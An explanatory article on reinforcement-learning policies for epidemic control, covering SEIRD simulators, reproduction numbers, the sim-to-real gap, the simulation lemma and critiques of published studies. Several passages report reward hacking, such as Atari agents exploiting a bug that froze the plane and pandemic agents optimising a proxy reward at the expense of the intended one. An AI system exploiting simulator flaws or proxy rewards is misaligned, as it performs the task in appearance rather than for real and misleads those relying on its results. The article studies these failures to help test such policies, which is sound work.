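# Epidemic-control policies trained in compartmental simulators: how they fail on real outbreaks and how to test them

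## What an epidemic simulator is and how a policy is trained in one

An epidemic-control policy is a rule that turns data about an outbreak into public-health measures, such as closing schools, locking down a district or expanding testing. Reinforcement learning finds such a rule by trial and error. A program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that score well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups put such an agent in the role of a government and scored it on infections, deaths and the cost of restrictions.

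The trials take place on a computer. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026), a review of the field, calls real ones "impractical or unethical". An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and no health ministry can open and close a city at random to see how many people die. Real trials would also take too long. *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 30,000 weekly decisions, which would take 577 years in a real city. *Exploring optimal control of epidemic spread using reinforcement learning* (Ohi, Mridha and colleagues, 2020) ran 7,000 complete epidemics in nearly ten days of computing.

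So the agent learns about disease only from an epidemic simulator, a program that computes how an infection would spread under a given set of measures.

### The SEIRD equations

Many of these simulators are compartmental models, which count people in health states and move them between states at set rates. The SEIRD model has five states: susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered and dead. In *Modeling and Optimization of Epidemiological Control Policies Through Reinforcement Learning*, a high-school research project, Rao (2024) trained two agents in an SEIRD model of 1,000 people, 70 of them infectious on the first day. The design and rates come from Ohi and colleagues.

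| State | Change per day | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | dS/dt = −βSI/N | People leave when they catch the infection |
| Exposed | dE/dt = βSI/N − σE | They arrive on infection and leave when they become infectious |
| Infectious | dI/dt = σE − (γ + μ)I | They leave by recovering or dying |
| Recovered | dR/dt = γI | Recoveries accumulate |
| Dead | dD/dt = μI | Deaths accumulate |

S, E, I, R and D are the numbers of people in each state, and N is the size of the whole population.

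The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone they met were still susceptible. It combines the number of contacts per day with the chance that a contact passes on the infection, as *Differentiating Contact with Symptomatic and Asymptomatic Infectious Individuals* explains. Rao's value is 0.12, or about one new infection every eight days. The factor S/N reduces the number of new infections because some of the people met have already had the disease.

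People move from exposed to infectious at rate σ, so they spend an average of 1/σ days in the exposed state, which is one day in Rao's model. Infectious people recover at a rate γ of 1/27 per day and die at a rate μ of 0.009 per day. They therefore leave the infectious state at a combined rate of 0.046 perday, after an average of 21.7 days. The share who die is μ/(γ + μ), or just under 20 per cent. This makes the disease much deadlier than Covid-19 as modelled by Khadilkar, Ganu and Seetharam (2020) in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning*, which assumed that 2 per cent of people with symptoms would die.

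The exposed state often causes confusion because two different delays begin at infection. *Toward Standardizing a Lexicon of Infectious Disease Modeling Terms* (Milwid, Steriu and colleagues, 2016) defines the latent period as the time until a person becomes infectious, and the incubation period as the time until symptoms appear. The two periods are the same length for some diseases, but a person with influenza, measles or chickenpox can infect others before feeling ill, so the latent period is shorter for those diseases.

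The exposed state in the equations above represents the latent period, since people in it infect nobody, but Rao labels σ the "incubation period". In Khadilkar and colleagues' model, people stay in the exposed state for an incubation period averaging ten days and can infect others from the first day. Copying that ten-day figure into Rao's equations would create a disease that people can't pass on for an average of ten days after catching it, and an agent trained on it would learn that it has plenty of time to respond.

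### Reproduction numbers and the growth rate

R0 is the average number of people one case infects when the whole population is susceptible. It follows directly from the equations. At the start of an outbreak S is almost equal to N, so the term βSI/N is close to βI, and each infectious person causes β new infections per day. They go on doing so for 1/(γ + μ) days on average. Nobody recovers or dies while in the exposed state, so every new infection eventually adds one infectious person. Therefore:

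R0 = β × 1/(γ + μ) = β/(γ + μ)

*Finding Reproduction Numbers for Epidemic Models and Predator-Prey Models* splits R0 for the SEIR model (the same model without deaths from the disease) into these two factors, the rate of new infections and the mean infectious period. With Rao's rates, R0 is 0.12 × 21.7, or 2.6. Ohi and colleagues report 3.24 for the same rates because they divide β by γ alone. That formula is correct only for a disease that kills nobody, the case for which Milwid and colleagues derive it, and at these rates death cuts a fifth of infections short.

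Rt is the same quantity at a later time t, under the conditions at that time. In this model, it equals R0 times the share of people still susceptible times the share of normal transmission that remains under current measures. Infections grow while Rt is above 1 and shrink when it is below. With an R0 of 2.6, Rt falls to 1 when 62 per cent of people are no longer susceptible, when measures remove 62 per cent of transmission, or through a combination of the two. At the outset, a measure that removes 25 per cent of transmission only slows the epidemic (Rt = 1.95), while one that removes 75 per cent makes it shrink (Rt = 0.65). Much of what an agent learns about lockdowns is which of its available measures bring Rt below 1.

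Reproduction numbers count infections per case and say nothing about time. The growth rate r does: it is the daily exponential rate at which infections rise or fall. *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model* gives the exact link for the early phase of an outbreak:

R0 = (1 + r × latent period) × (1 + r × infectious period)

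For Rao's disease this gives r = 0.066 per day, so infections double about every ten days. If the latent period were five days instead of one, R0 would still be 2.6 but doubling would take two weeks.

The infectious period matters even more. An SEIR model in *The effects of local homogeneity assumptions in metapopulation models of infectious disease* has a lower R0 than Rao's, 2.23, and the same one-day latent period, but an infectious period of only 2.15 days. New generations of cases therefore follow each other quickly, r is 0.32, and infections double in a little over two days. If an authority reviews its measures once a week, infections grow between reviews by a factor of 1.6 with Rao's disease and by a factor of more than nine with the other. Agents trained in two simulators with similar R0 values can therefore learn very different limits on how long they can wait.

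### What the equations take for granted

The product SI in the infection term means that every infectious person is equally likely to meet every other person. Epidemiologists call this homogeneous mixing, and *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* lists it as part of the standard SEIR model. The simulated population has no households, schools or care homes, and old people have as many contacts as teenagers.

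The rates in a training simulator are also constant, except that β changes when the agent changes the restrictions. β does not drift with the seasons or jump when a new variant arrives, and people do not choose to stay home because hospitals are filling up.

A less visible assumption is that people leave each state at a constant rate, so the chance of leaving today is the same for someone who entered yesterday and someone who entered a month ago. The time spent in the state then follows an exponential distribution. With Rao's rates, a quarter of infectious people stop being infectious within about six days, while a tenth remain infectious for more than 50. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, call this unrealistic for most infections, where durations cluster around the average. The usual fix is to divide the state into several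 sub-states that people pass through in turn, which makes the durations vary less without changing their mean.

### One weekly decision

Khadilkar and colleagues' simulator extends the SEIRD model to a network of 640 Indian districts. Its learning loop is easy to follow because the agent makes one simple choice per district per week.

The week begins with an observation, here a list of eight numbers: the district's population; the fractions of its residents who have symptoms, have recovered and have died; the fraction of the whole country with symptoms; the number of people elsewhere who might bring infection into the district; and the recent rises in symptomatic cases locally and nationally.

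A small neural network uses these eight numbers to estimate the long-run reward of locking the district down this week and of keeping it open. The agent is more likely to take the action with the higher estimate, but it chooses by a weighted random draw so that it keeps testing the other action. If locking down has an estimate 0.2 points higher, the agent locks down about 73 per cent of the time.

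The action then changes transmission. A locked district has no travel in or out, and only 1 per cent of its people come into contact with one another on a given day. A plain compartmental model represents the same step by multiplying β by a factor. Mai and colleagues, for example, multiply β by (1 − 0.8m) when a proportion m of people comply with a mask mandate, so full compliance leaves a fifth of normal transmission. The modeller assumes these factors, so the agent cannot learn from the simulator that masks or lockdowns work less well in reality.

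The simulator runs forward seven days at the new level of transmission, and the program then computes a reward. Khadilkar and colleagues subtract points for new infections, new deaths and the lockdown itself, and add a final score at the end of the simulated year. In a district of two million people, one week of lockdown carries the same penalty as 0.4 infections or 0.15 deaths, so preventing a single infection offsets more than two weeks of lockdown. The trained policy locked down many districts early and released them slowly. In the simulation, it needed fewer lockdowns than rules that close a district once symptomatic cases pass a fixed threshold. The choice of penalties influenced this result, and Khadilkar and colleagues say that different penalties would produce different policies.

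In the last step, after the simulated year ends, the program calculates how much reward followed each decision and adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to those figures. The next year begins with slightly better estimates. The reward improved little after about 25 simulated years, each with up to 33,280 district-level decisions.

Rao's agent decides daily and chooses among no restriction, social distancing, lockdown, and lockdown with a curfew. It receives seven numbers for each of the last 30 days through a recurrent network, a neural network suited to sequences. It gets this history because a restriction imposed today shows up in the case counts only later. The agents of Mai and colleagues set several measures at once, each on a continuous scale, and observe the exact number of people in every compartment. No real authority has that information, and Mai and colleagues list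 partial observation as future work.

### Fixed plans and feedback policies

A fixed plan is a schedule of measures set in advance, such as alternating seven days open and seven days closed. A feedback policy chooses each measure based on what has happened so far. There are far too many plans to check one by one. Mai and colleagues count 8^52, or about 10^47, for just three on-or-off measures over 52 weeks. Reinforcement learning avoids checking every plan by learning what to do in each situation.

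Feedback should matter most when an outbreak does not go as expected. Ohi and colleagues compared their trained agent with the seven-on, seven-off plan in a simulator with random events. Under the plan, 34.5 per cent of the population caught the disease. Adding a 40-day lockdown first reduced that to 11.5 per cent, but infections came back later. The agent, which tended to lock down when active cases and the reproduction number were both high, kept the epidemic curve flatter than either version of the plan did.

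In Rao's results, one agent, whose reward was meant to balance health and the economy, learned to start with a ten-day lockdown and then repeat a cycle of three days of lockdown and one day without restrictions. The other, whose reward gave more weight to the economy, learned to repeat a cycle of ten days of lockdown and twenty days open.

| Strategy in Rao's simulator | Days until 25% infected | Economic status |
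|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 50 | 60% |
| Social distancing throughout | 80 | 40% |
| Lockdown throughout | 150 | 20% |
| Balanced agent | 80 | 40% |
| Economy-weighted agent | 75 | 60% |

The balanced agent did no better than permanent social distancing, as Rao acknowledges. The economy-weighted agent did improve on the simple options: it delayed infections by 25 days compared with doing nothing, at no measured economic cost. (The economic measure is a count of people able to work, scaled down by an assumed factor for each restriction.)

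But both agents trained on repetitions of one epidemic, with the same rates and the same 70 initial cases, and Rao tested them on that epidemic again. Because the equations contain no chance events, replaying either agent's actions as a fixed timetable would give exactly the same result. The test therefore cannot show whether the agents had learned to respond to an outbreak or had only found a good timetable for this one. Rao's suggestion that the method suits "any pandemic, at any stage" goes well beyond what this test supports.

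*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* describes two further projects in which agents trained in SEIR models also chose short lockdown cycles. This agreement adds little support, because those agents were trained on closely related equations, and the similar results may reflect the equations more than anything about real epidemics.

Mai and colleagues run their trained policy forward in the simulator and report the resulting year of measures. A government that adopted this schedule would be following a fixed plan, even though a feedback policy produced it. To benefit from feedback, the government would have to give the policy new data every week and follow each updated recommendation.

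### Compartmental and agent-based simulators

An agent-based simulator follows individual people instead of counting them in groups. Each simulated person moves about, meets particular others and may catch the infection from them. "Agent" here means a simulated person, not the learning program. Of the 13 studies Bolshov and Chumachenko reviewed, six used compartmental simulators, six used agent-based ones and one used a hybrid.

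Ohi and colleagues chose an agent-based simulator because, they argue, differential equations include neither randomness nor superspreaders, people who infect unusually many others. An agent that sees the same smooth curve every time can overfit to it. In their simulator, 10,000 people move at random on a grid, and those who survive the infection recover after 21 to 27 days. A constant recovery rate would also produce some much shorter and much longer infections. Rao took the agent and reward from this work but trained on differential equations, without the randomness that Ohi and colleagues considered essential.

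The main argument for using equations is that they take less computation. Mai and colleagues point out that training needs a great many simulated weeks, that stochastic models take more computation than deterministic ones, and that agent-based models are often limited to a million people. Ohi and colleagues kept their population at 10,000 because computing time rose with the square of its size. Bolshov and Chumachenko describe a more recent agent-based simulator, PaCAR, with more than ten million simulated people, enough for King County in the United States or a large part of Beijing.

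But more detail does not make a simulator correct. The people on a grid still move at random and have no families or workplaces, and an agent-based model needs many more assumed numbers than an SEIRD model does. Ohi and colleagues checked their grid against the SEIRD equations and reported a close match, with an average reproduction number of 3.2 on the grid and 3.24 for the equations. The correct figure for those equations is 2.6, so the two agree less closely than reported. Even an exact match would not have shown that either simulator describes a real epidemic.

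### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in its training simulator and in the real system. It comes from parameter error, where the simulator has the right equations but the wrong numbers in them, and structural error, where the equations leave out or misstate a process.

A small parameter error can change whether an intervention shrinks the epidemic. A lockdown that removes 65 per cent of transmission lowers Rt to 0.91 if R0 is 2.6, so the epidemic shrinks. If R0 is actually 3.24, the same lockdown lowers Rt only to 1.13, and the epidemic keeps growing. Mai and colleagues assume that the disease rates are known in advance, and warn that the learned policies are "heavily influenced" by them.

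Structural error is harder to find, because no choice of parameter values removes it. Rao lists several possible sources in the SEIRD model: real people would not all obey the restrictions, and infection would spread differently by age and place. The exponential waiting times are another possible source, since Wearing and colleagues found that they make isolating patients look more effective than it is. They leave a few people infectious for a very long time, and isolation removes those long infections. When most people are infectious for about the same length of time, there are few long infections to remove, so isolation's success depends on finding cases early.

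It can be hard to tell which kind of error a simulator has. Khadilkar and colleagues fitted theirs to reported cases from India, and it matched the first weeks reasonably well. But after the national lockdown of March 2020, case growth slowed less than most models of a moderately effective lockdown would predict. The lockdown may have been weaker than assumed, which would be a parameter error, or large gatherings may have broken quarantine, a process the simulator did not include. They also considered that testing was still catching up with earlier infections, which would mean the error was partly in the data.

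## Finding what the policy takes from its simulator

A simulator error matters only if it changes what the agent learns to do. If the reward depends only on infections and the simulator overstates them by 10 per cent under every policy, the agent still learns the right policy, because the policies still rank in the same order. If the simulator overstates only the effect of school closures, the agent may close schools when another measure would have worked better.

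A reviewer can find such errors by following one decision through the training loop, from observation to reward, and writing down every number and equation behind it. The trained policy still depends on these choices when it runs on a real outbreak, but they can't be read from its neural network, so the reviewer needs the simulator's code or a full description of it.

This list is still necessary when the simulator has a good forecasting record. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) points out that the settings that make a simulator predict best generally don't produce the best real-world policy. Fitting a simulator to data rewards accuracy everywhere, even where it has no bearing on the decision.

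### Why an optimiser finds the errors

Suppose an agent controlling Rao's disease, which has an R0 of 2.6, can choose either to close schools and venues or to impose a full lockdown, which costs twice as much. The closures remove 64 per cent of transmission in the simulator but 55 per cent in reality, while the lockdown removes 70 per cent in both. During training, the closures bring Rt down to 0.94, so the agent learns to rely on them because they shrink the epidemic at half the cost. In a real outbreak, Rt would be 1.17 with the closures, and infections would keep growing.

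If the error is reversed, so that the closures remove 55 per cent in the simulator and 64 per cent in reality, the agent picks the lockdown. The epidemic shrinks, although the country used a stricter measure than it needed. An agent uses an overrated measure more and drops an underrated one, so the errors that remain in the finished policy are mostly overestimates.

For the same reason, the selected policy's simulated score comes out too high even when the simulator errs in both directions equally often. Imagine a set of policies that all perform equally well in reality, and a simulator that scores each one either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. The average error is zero, but the higher of two scores will be 5 points too high on average. The highest of ten will almost always be 10 points too high, and reinforcement learning compares far more than ten policies.

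Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. In their work on robots, they consider an agent that trains on several simulators with randomly drawn parameters. On average, the best score it can find on that sample is at least as high as the best score any policy could achieve across the whole range of parameters. The expected gap shrinks as the sample grows, so it is largest for an agent that trains on a single set of parameters, as Rao's did.

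Policies sometimes exploit their simulator in obvious ways. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in an Atari flying game for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some of the agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, cites a more general hypothesis from 2010 that the best-performing solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulation represents poorly.

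In an epidemic simulator, the same fault would produce an ordinary-looking schedule of measures, and nobody would notice it from reading the schedule. For instance, an agent may rely too heavily on isolating patients because the simulator's exponentially distributed infectious periods make isolation look more effective than it is.

A better simulator reduces the problem but probably can't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. The paper proves that if an agent can vary the probabilities of its actions freely, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order (leaving aside the trivial case where all policies score the same). Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not help. The proof covers only systems with a finite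 number of states and actions, whereas the quantities in SEIRD equations are continuous. It also allows the reversal to be too small to matter, so the useful question is how large the reversals are.

### An audit of one published policy

In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) set out to show how to test a pandemic policy before anyone uses it. In the first stage, they trained an agent on COVID-19 data from 186 countries and compared its choices with what governments did. In the second, they used an SEIRD simulator.

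Their agent is a dueling double deep Q-network. Like Khadilkar and colleagues' network, it estimates the long-run reward of each action. "Dueling" means that it splits the estimate into the value of the current situation and the extra value of each action. "Double" means that it picks an action with one set of estimates and scores it with another, because using the same set for both would overstate the chosen action's value. This corrects the coin-toss problem within the agent's own estimates, but not errors in the simulator, because both sets come from the same simulated epidemics.

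The agent observes seven numbers: confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths, the growth rate of each, and the population. Once a week it chooses one of three lockdown levels (none, limits on public gatherings, nationwide lockdown) and one of three travel levels (none, flight suspension, closed borders). The reward weights fewer infections, fewer deaths and more recoveries in the ratio 2:1:1 and includes no penalty for restrictions.

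Most of this design comes from *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic* (Kwak, Ling and Hui, 2021), in which the agent received six more features of each country, including its population density, life expectancy and GDP. Abdollahi and colleagues dropped those six to keep the data consistent with the SEIRD model. The simulator therefore shaped even the agent trained on real data, which cannot distinguish a country with an old population from one with a young population.

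On the test data, the agent's cumulative reward after 100 weeks was about 12.5 per cent of the population, compared with 9.5 per cent for governments. It chose gathering limits with flight suspension 57 per cent of the time and flight suspension alone 41 per cent of the time, and never chose a strict lockdown. Abdollahi and colleagues interpret this as a learned preference for balanced, moderate measures.

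That interpretation fits poorly with the reward, which did not penalize restrictions. If strict lockdowns reduced infections further in the agent's data, nothing in the reward would have discouraged them. A more likely explanation is that governments locked down hardest when their outbreaks were worst, so strict lockdowns appear in the records alongside high case counts. Kwak and colleagues used the same nine actions and the same 2:1:1 ratio, and their agent did use full lockdowns, earlier and for shorter periods than governments did. The later study's agent may therefore avoid lockdowns because of how that study prepared its data and features.

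Comparing the agent with governments requires an estimate of what would have happened under the agent's preferred measures, because the records show only what happened under the measures governments took. Abdollahi and colleagues write that they ran parallel simulations from identical starting conditions, but they do not describe the model that produced the outcomes. They also describe training sequences of 700 days, yet the dataset they cite, from Kwak and colleagues, covers 299 days of 2020. If their copy covers the same dates, no country's record is long enough for such a sequence.

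The reward is also ambiguous, because Abdollahi and colleagues do not say whether "infection" counts people who are currently infected or all cases so far. If it means current infections, the weekly changes add up to zero over an outbreak that rises and dies away, so the total reward before discounting is recoveries minus deaths. If 2 per cent of those infected die, the agent would earn 48 points for an outbreak that infects half the population and 9.6 for one that infects a tenth, so it would do best by letting the disease spread. Counting all cases so far would avoid this, but total rewards would then normally be negative, and the reported totals are positive.

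The second stage leaves out more. The appendix prints the SEIRD equations with a constant transmission rate β. It gives no parameter values and no term for lockdowns or travel limits, so in the equations as printed, all nine actions produce the same epidemic. The actions must have had some effect in the program, because results improved during training, but a reader cannot tell how strong it was. The equations also describe a closed population with no infections arriving from abroad, so travel limits could work only through an assumed reduction in β, rather than by keeping infected travelers out.

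The reported results also show that the printed equations can't be the whole simulator. Abdollahi and colleagues report that recoveries rose over training while deaths fell. But in their equations, a fixed share μ of the people who leave the infectious state die and the rest recover, so deaths and recoveries always rise or fall together. Perhaps the program raised the death rate when hospitals were full, since a figure caption associates infection rates above 1 or 2 per cent of the population with higher mortality. If so, the agent learned to stay below a hard-coded threshold, and its value and the size of the jump in mortality matter as much as β.

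Abdollahi and colleagues present the second stage as a test on scenarios beyond the historical data. They compare the average epidemic in the first fifth of training with that in the last fifth. Early in training the agent acts mostly at random (the share of random actions falls from 100 to 10 per cent over the first 500 of 1,000 simulated epidemics), so the comparison shows that a trained agent beats a mostly random one in the simulator used for training. They show no results for outbreaks the agent had not trained on.

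They warn that "agents may learn simulation artifacts rather than genuine dynamics", and they expect the two stages together to reduce that risk. But as they describe it, each stage trains its own agent in its own environment and doesn't test the other stage's policy, so an artefact learned in either one would go unnoticed.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement-learning theory has a standard result on how far a simulated score can be from the real one. The simulation lemma compares two systems, here the simulator and reality, under these conditions:

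- Both have the same states and actions, and the same policy runs in both.
- The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and the expected reward differs between the two systems by at most e_R.
- In every state, the probabilities of the possible next states differ by at most e_T in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences. It runs from 0, for identical forecasts, to 2, for forecasts with no outcome in common.
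- A reward one step later counts g times as much, where the discount factor g is below 1.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward, which can be at most 1/(1 − g). The lemma then gives:

difference in value ≤ e_R/(1 − g) + g × e_T/(2(1 − g)²)

With weekly decisions and a discount factor of 0.98, the agent in effect plans about 50 weeks ahead, and the highest possible value is 50. If the rewards are exact and e_T is 0.02, meaning the simulator puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong outcomes each week, the formula allows a value error of 24.5, or 0.49 of the whole range. A policy that looks excellent in the simulator could therefore be mediocre in reality. An error of 0.02 in the rewards alone would allow a value error of only 0.02 of the range. The second term is divided by the square of 1 − g, so doubling the planning horizon roughly quadruples the effect of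 a transition error.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the original formula overstates the worst-case error. The formula adds 1 per cent of misplaced probability every week, so over a long enough period the total exceeds 100 per cent. But after 50 weeks the two forecasts must still share at least 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, of their probability. The corrected bound for the same example is 0.33 of the range.

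The lemma's bound cannot be tightened in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. They compare two systems. One stays for ever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. The other has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. An epidemic would behave like this if every early mistake were permanent. In most epidemics some early mistakes can be corrected, so the lemma gives the largest possible error rather than the likely one.

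The lemma bounds how much one policy's value can differ between two systems. A builder also wants to know how much worse the policy trained in the simulator is than the best policy for the real world. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the lemma's bound, because the simulator may overestimate the trained policy's value and underestimate the best policy's. In the example, the limit on the loss is 0.66 of the range.

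It is also hard to check that the error is small in every state, because data cover only the states that past decisions led to. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that measures the error on the recorded data instead, but adds a second term that grows with the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. In the records that Abdollahi and colleagues used, governments combined gathering limits with flight suspension about 7 per cent of the time, while the agent did so 57 per cent of the time. The agent therefore relies most on a combination for which there is relatively little evidence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from past records, warns that this kind of shift can make real performance substantially worse than predicted.

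The lemma is not useful for a deterministic simulator, such as one that solves the SEIRD equations, because the simulator predicts a single next state with certainty. Suppose it predicts 1,204 infectious people next week and the correct equations would give 1,203. The two predictions have no outcome in common, so the L1 distance between them is 2, the same as if the simulator had predicted a million. Any parameter error that changes the next state gives this maximum distance, and the corrected bound becomes 0.98 of the range.

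Adding chance events helps only while case numbers are small. If weekly infections vary at random around their mean, as independent events would, a simulator that expects 102 where the truth is 100 has an L1 error of about 0.16. With 10,200 against 10,000, also a 2 per cent error, the L1 error is about 1.4, because the random variation is small compared with the gap. A builder needs a measure under which 1,204 is close to 1,203. Lobel and Parr point to existing work on such measures for systems where nearby states lead to nearby states.

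### How small errors compound

We can calculate the error in a simulator's case numbers from the error in its daily growth rate, r. Early in an outbreak, infections grow by a factor of e^(rt) over t days. If the simulator's r is too low by 0.02 per day, its case numbers are too low by a factor of e^(0.02t).

| Days ahead | Real cases divided by simulated cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 1.15 |
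| 30 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 6.0 |

A one-day error of 2 per cent would be hidden by the noise in any real case count, but compounded over 60 days it becomes a 3.3-fold error. For Rao's disease, whose r is 0.066, a transmission rate of 0.144 instead of 0.12 would cause an error this large. Infections would then reach the level that the agent learned to expect after 60 days in only 46, and a policy that had learned to wait until day 50 would act too late.

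The table assumes that nothing slows the epidemic. In a real epidemic, immunity and restrictions eventually limit the difference, and a feedback policy can correct some of the error as it goes.

One response is to make the agent plan less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for the longest horizon at which a simulator cannot seriously misrank two policies. Suppose a misranking is serious if one policy is better by more than one week's maximum reward in the simulator but worse by more than that in reality. If the simulator misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each weekly step, the safe horizon is 11 weeks. It falls to two weeks if the simulator is deterministic and has any error at all. But deaths follow infections by weeks, so an agent that gives little weight to later weeks will undervalue an early lockdown.

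### Assumptions to record

Recording each rate with its equation helps prevent errors, because the same symbol can mean different things. Rao's μ is a daily death rate, whereas Abdollahi and colleagues' μ is the share of infected people who die. Copying Rao's 0.009 into their equations would lower that share from just under 20 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

The reward needs the same care, because what it omits can matter more as the agent gets better. Pan and colleagues trained agents in a COVID-19 simulator with population data from Austin, Texas, and left political cost out of the reward. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did better on the training reward but worse once political cost was included, because they imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of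 infection.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a similar pattern in a pandemic simulator. The training reward was correlated with the intended reward under an ordinary policy, but the correlation broke down when an agent optimised the training reward, and the agent did worse on the intended reward than the ordinary policy. Penalising the agent for straying far from the situations and actions typical of the ordinary policy prevented this.

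| Assumption | What to record | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Rates | Value, unit, equation and source of each; a plausible range; whether it can change during an outbreak | Recompute R0, the growth rate and the share who die |
| Structure | The health states; who meets whom; how the time spent in each state varies; whether infection can arrive from outside | Look for measures that the equations cannot represent |
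| Effect of each action | Transmission left under every measure and combination; the delay before it works; how long people comply; the evidence | Hold each action constant and compute Rt |
| Observations | What the agent sees, how late it arrives and how much is missing | Ask whether a health ministry would have that number on that day |
| Reward | Every term with its weight and unit; known costs left out; discount factor; length of the simulated period | Score an uncontrolled epidemic and a permanent lockdown by hand |

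To test whether the policy depends on an entry in the completed list, one can change that entry to another plausible value, retrain, and compare the recommended measures. Kwak and colleagues varied the period their training data covered. Trained on the first three months of the pandemic, their agent began with heavy restrictions and had eased them to the minimum level by the end of March. Trained on the most recent three months, it recommended roughly what governments were already doing. Because the advice changed with the period, anyone using that policy would need a reason to prefer one period over the other.

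## Checking the transmission rate

Suppose an agent trains on a disease with an R0 of 2.5 and learns to respond to rising cases with measures that cut transmission by 60 per cent. In the simulator these hold Rt at 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, so infections stay level and the agent has no incentive to impose stricter measures. If the real pathogen has an R0 of 3.5, the same measures are just as disruptive but leave Rt at 1.4, which slows the epidemic without stabilising it. With a latent period of three days and an infectious period of five, infections then double about every 15 days and grow about 16-fold in 60 days.

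Overestimating the transmission rate leads to unnecessary economic harm and loss of freedom rather than deaths. Suppose an agent trained at an R0 of 3.5 learns to remove 80 per cent of transmission until infections have fallen tenfold. In its simulator, Rt is 0.7 and the fall takes about 57 days. If the real R0 is 2.5, Rt is 0.5 and the fall takes 32 days, so a plan with a fixed duration would keep the lockdown in place for 25 days too long. A milder measure would also have worked, since removing 65 per cent of transmission brings Rt below 0.9. This error is harder to notice because falling case numbers look like success.

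In *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, Arango and Pelov (2020) show how closely a learned schedule follows the assumed transmission rate. Each day, an agent opens or locks down a simulated region of 20 million people to keep intensive-care use near a limit. Lockdown always brings the reproduction number to 0.7. Arango and Pelov trained a separate agent for each reproduction number they assumed for the open region.

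| Reproduction number while open | Average days open | Average days locked down | Average reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3 | 6 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 1.02 |
| 1.3 | 5 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 3 | 1.01 |

The last column averages the values, weighted by number of days, using a formula that Arango and Pelov propose. Every agent found the cycle that brings this average to about 1. Arango and Pelov did not test one agent's cycle on another's disease, but their formula gives the average that would result. The five-open, four-closed cycle would average 1.26 if the open value were really 1.7, and infections would grow. The three-open, six-closed cycle would average 0.9 if the open value were really 1.3, but two-thirds of days would be in lockdown when fewer than half would be enough.

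### Why early data leave the rate uncertain

R0 can be estimated from the first weeks of the outbreak, but the estimate is imprecise because there are few cases. Suppose a country reports 20 cases in one week and 56 in the next. With the latent and infectious periods above, that growth corresponds to an R0 of 2.5. Random variation in the two counts alone gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 3.5, and superspreading would widen the range further. Ten times as many cases would narrow the 1.7 to 3.5 interval to between 2.2 and 2.8, but at this growth rate weekly cases take another 16 days to increase tenfold.

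People also change their behaviour while the data are being collected. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) fitted a simple compartmental model to the first wave in China, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. In France the reproduction number fell from 3.8 to 2.3 about two weeks before the lockdown, when the government had not yet imposed any measures. Casella does not know the cause but suggests that news from Italy had frightened people. An agent trained in a simulator that used the earlier figure would have trained on an epidemic in which cases doubled every 2.8 days, while real cases were by then doubling every 5.3 days.

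A correct estimate of the transmission rate can become wrong when a new variant appears. A variant that spreads 40 per cent more easily raises an R0 of 2.5 to 3.5, but the change shows up slowly in total case numbers. Suppose the 60 per cent cut in transmission is holding the old variant level when the new one accounts for 1 per cent of infections. Total infections rise by only 3 per cent after 30 days and 15 per cent after 60 days, when the new variant has grown 16-fold and is about to dominate.

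### The reporting share

Health authorities count reported cases, which are an unknown share of all infections. If that share stays constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, so the growth rate still gives the right R0. Casella relies on this. He puts the number of infectious people at two to three times the number who will ever test positive, but argues that the ratio matters only once immunity begins to slow the epidemic.

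The share rarely stays constant at the start of an outbreak, because laboratories are still expanding their testing. Two quite different outbreaks can then produce the same curve of reported cases:

- R0 is 3.5, and the authorities detect 10 per cent of infections throughout.
- R0 is 2.5, and the share they detect rises steadily from 10 to 28 per cent over two weeks.

In both outbreaks, reported cases grow exponentially at a rate of 22 per cent per day. In the second, infections grow at only 15 per cent per day, and the rest of the growth in reported cases comes from testing that detects a rising share of infections. Fitting a model to the case counts cannot distinguish the two outbreaks, although a 60 per cent cut in transmission controls only the second. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the data determine a combination of two quantities but not either one separately.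 Separate evidence on the share of infections detected, such as random testing of the population, can show which outbreak is under way.

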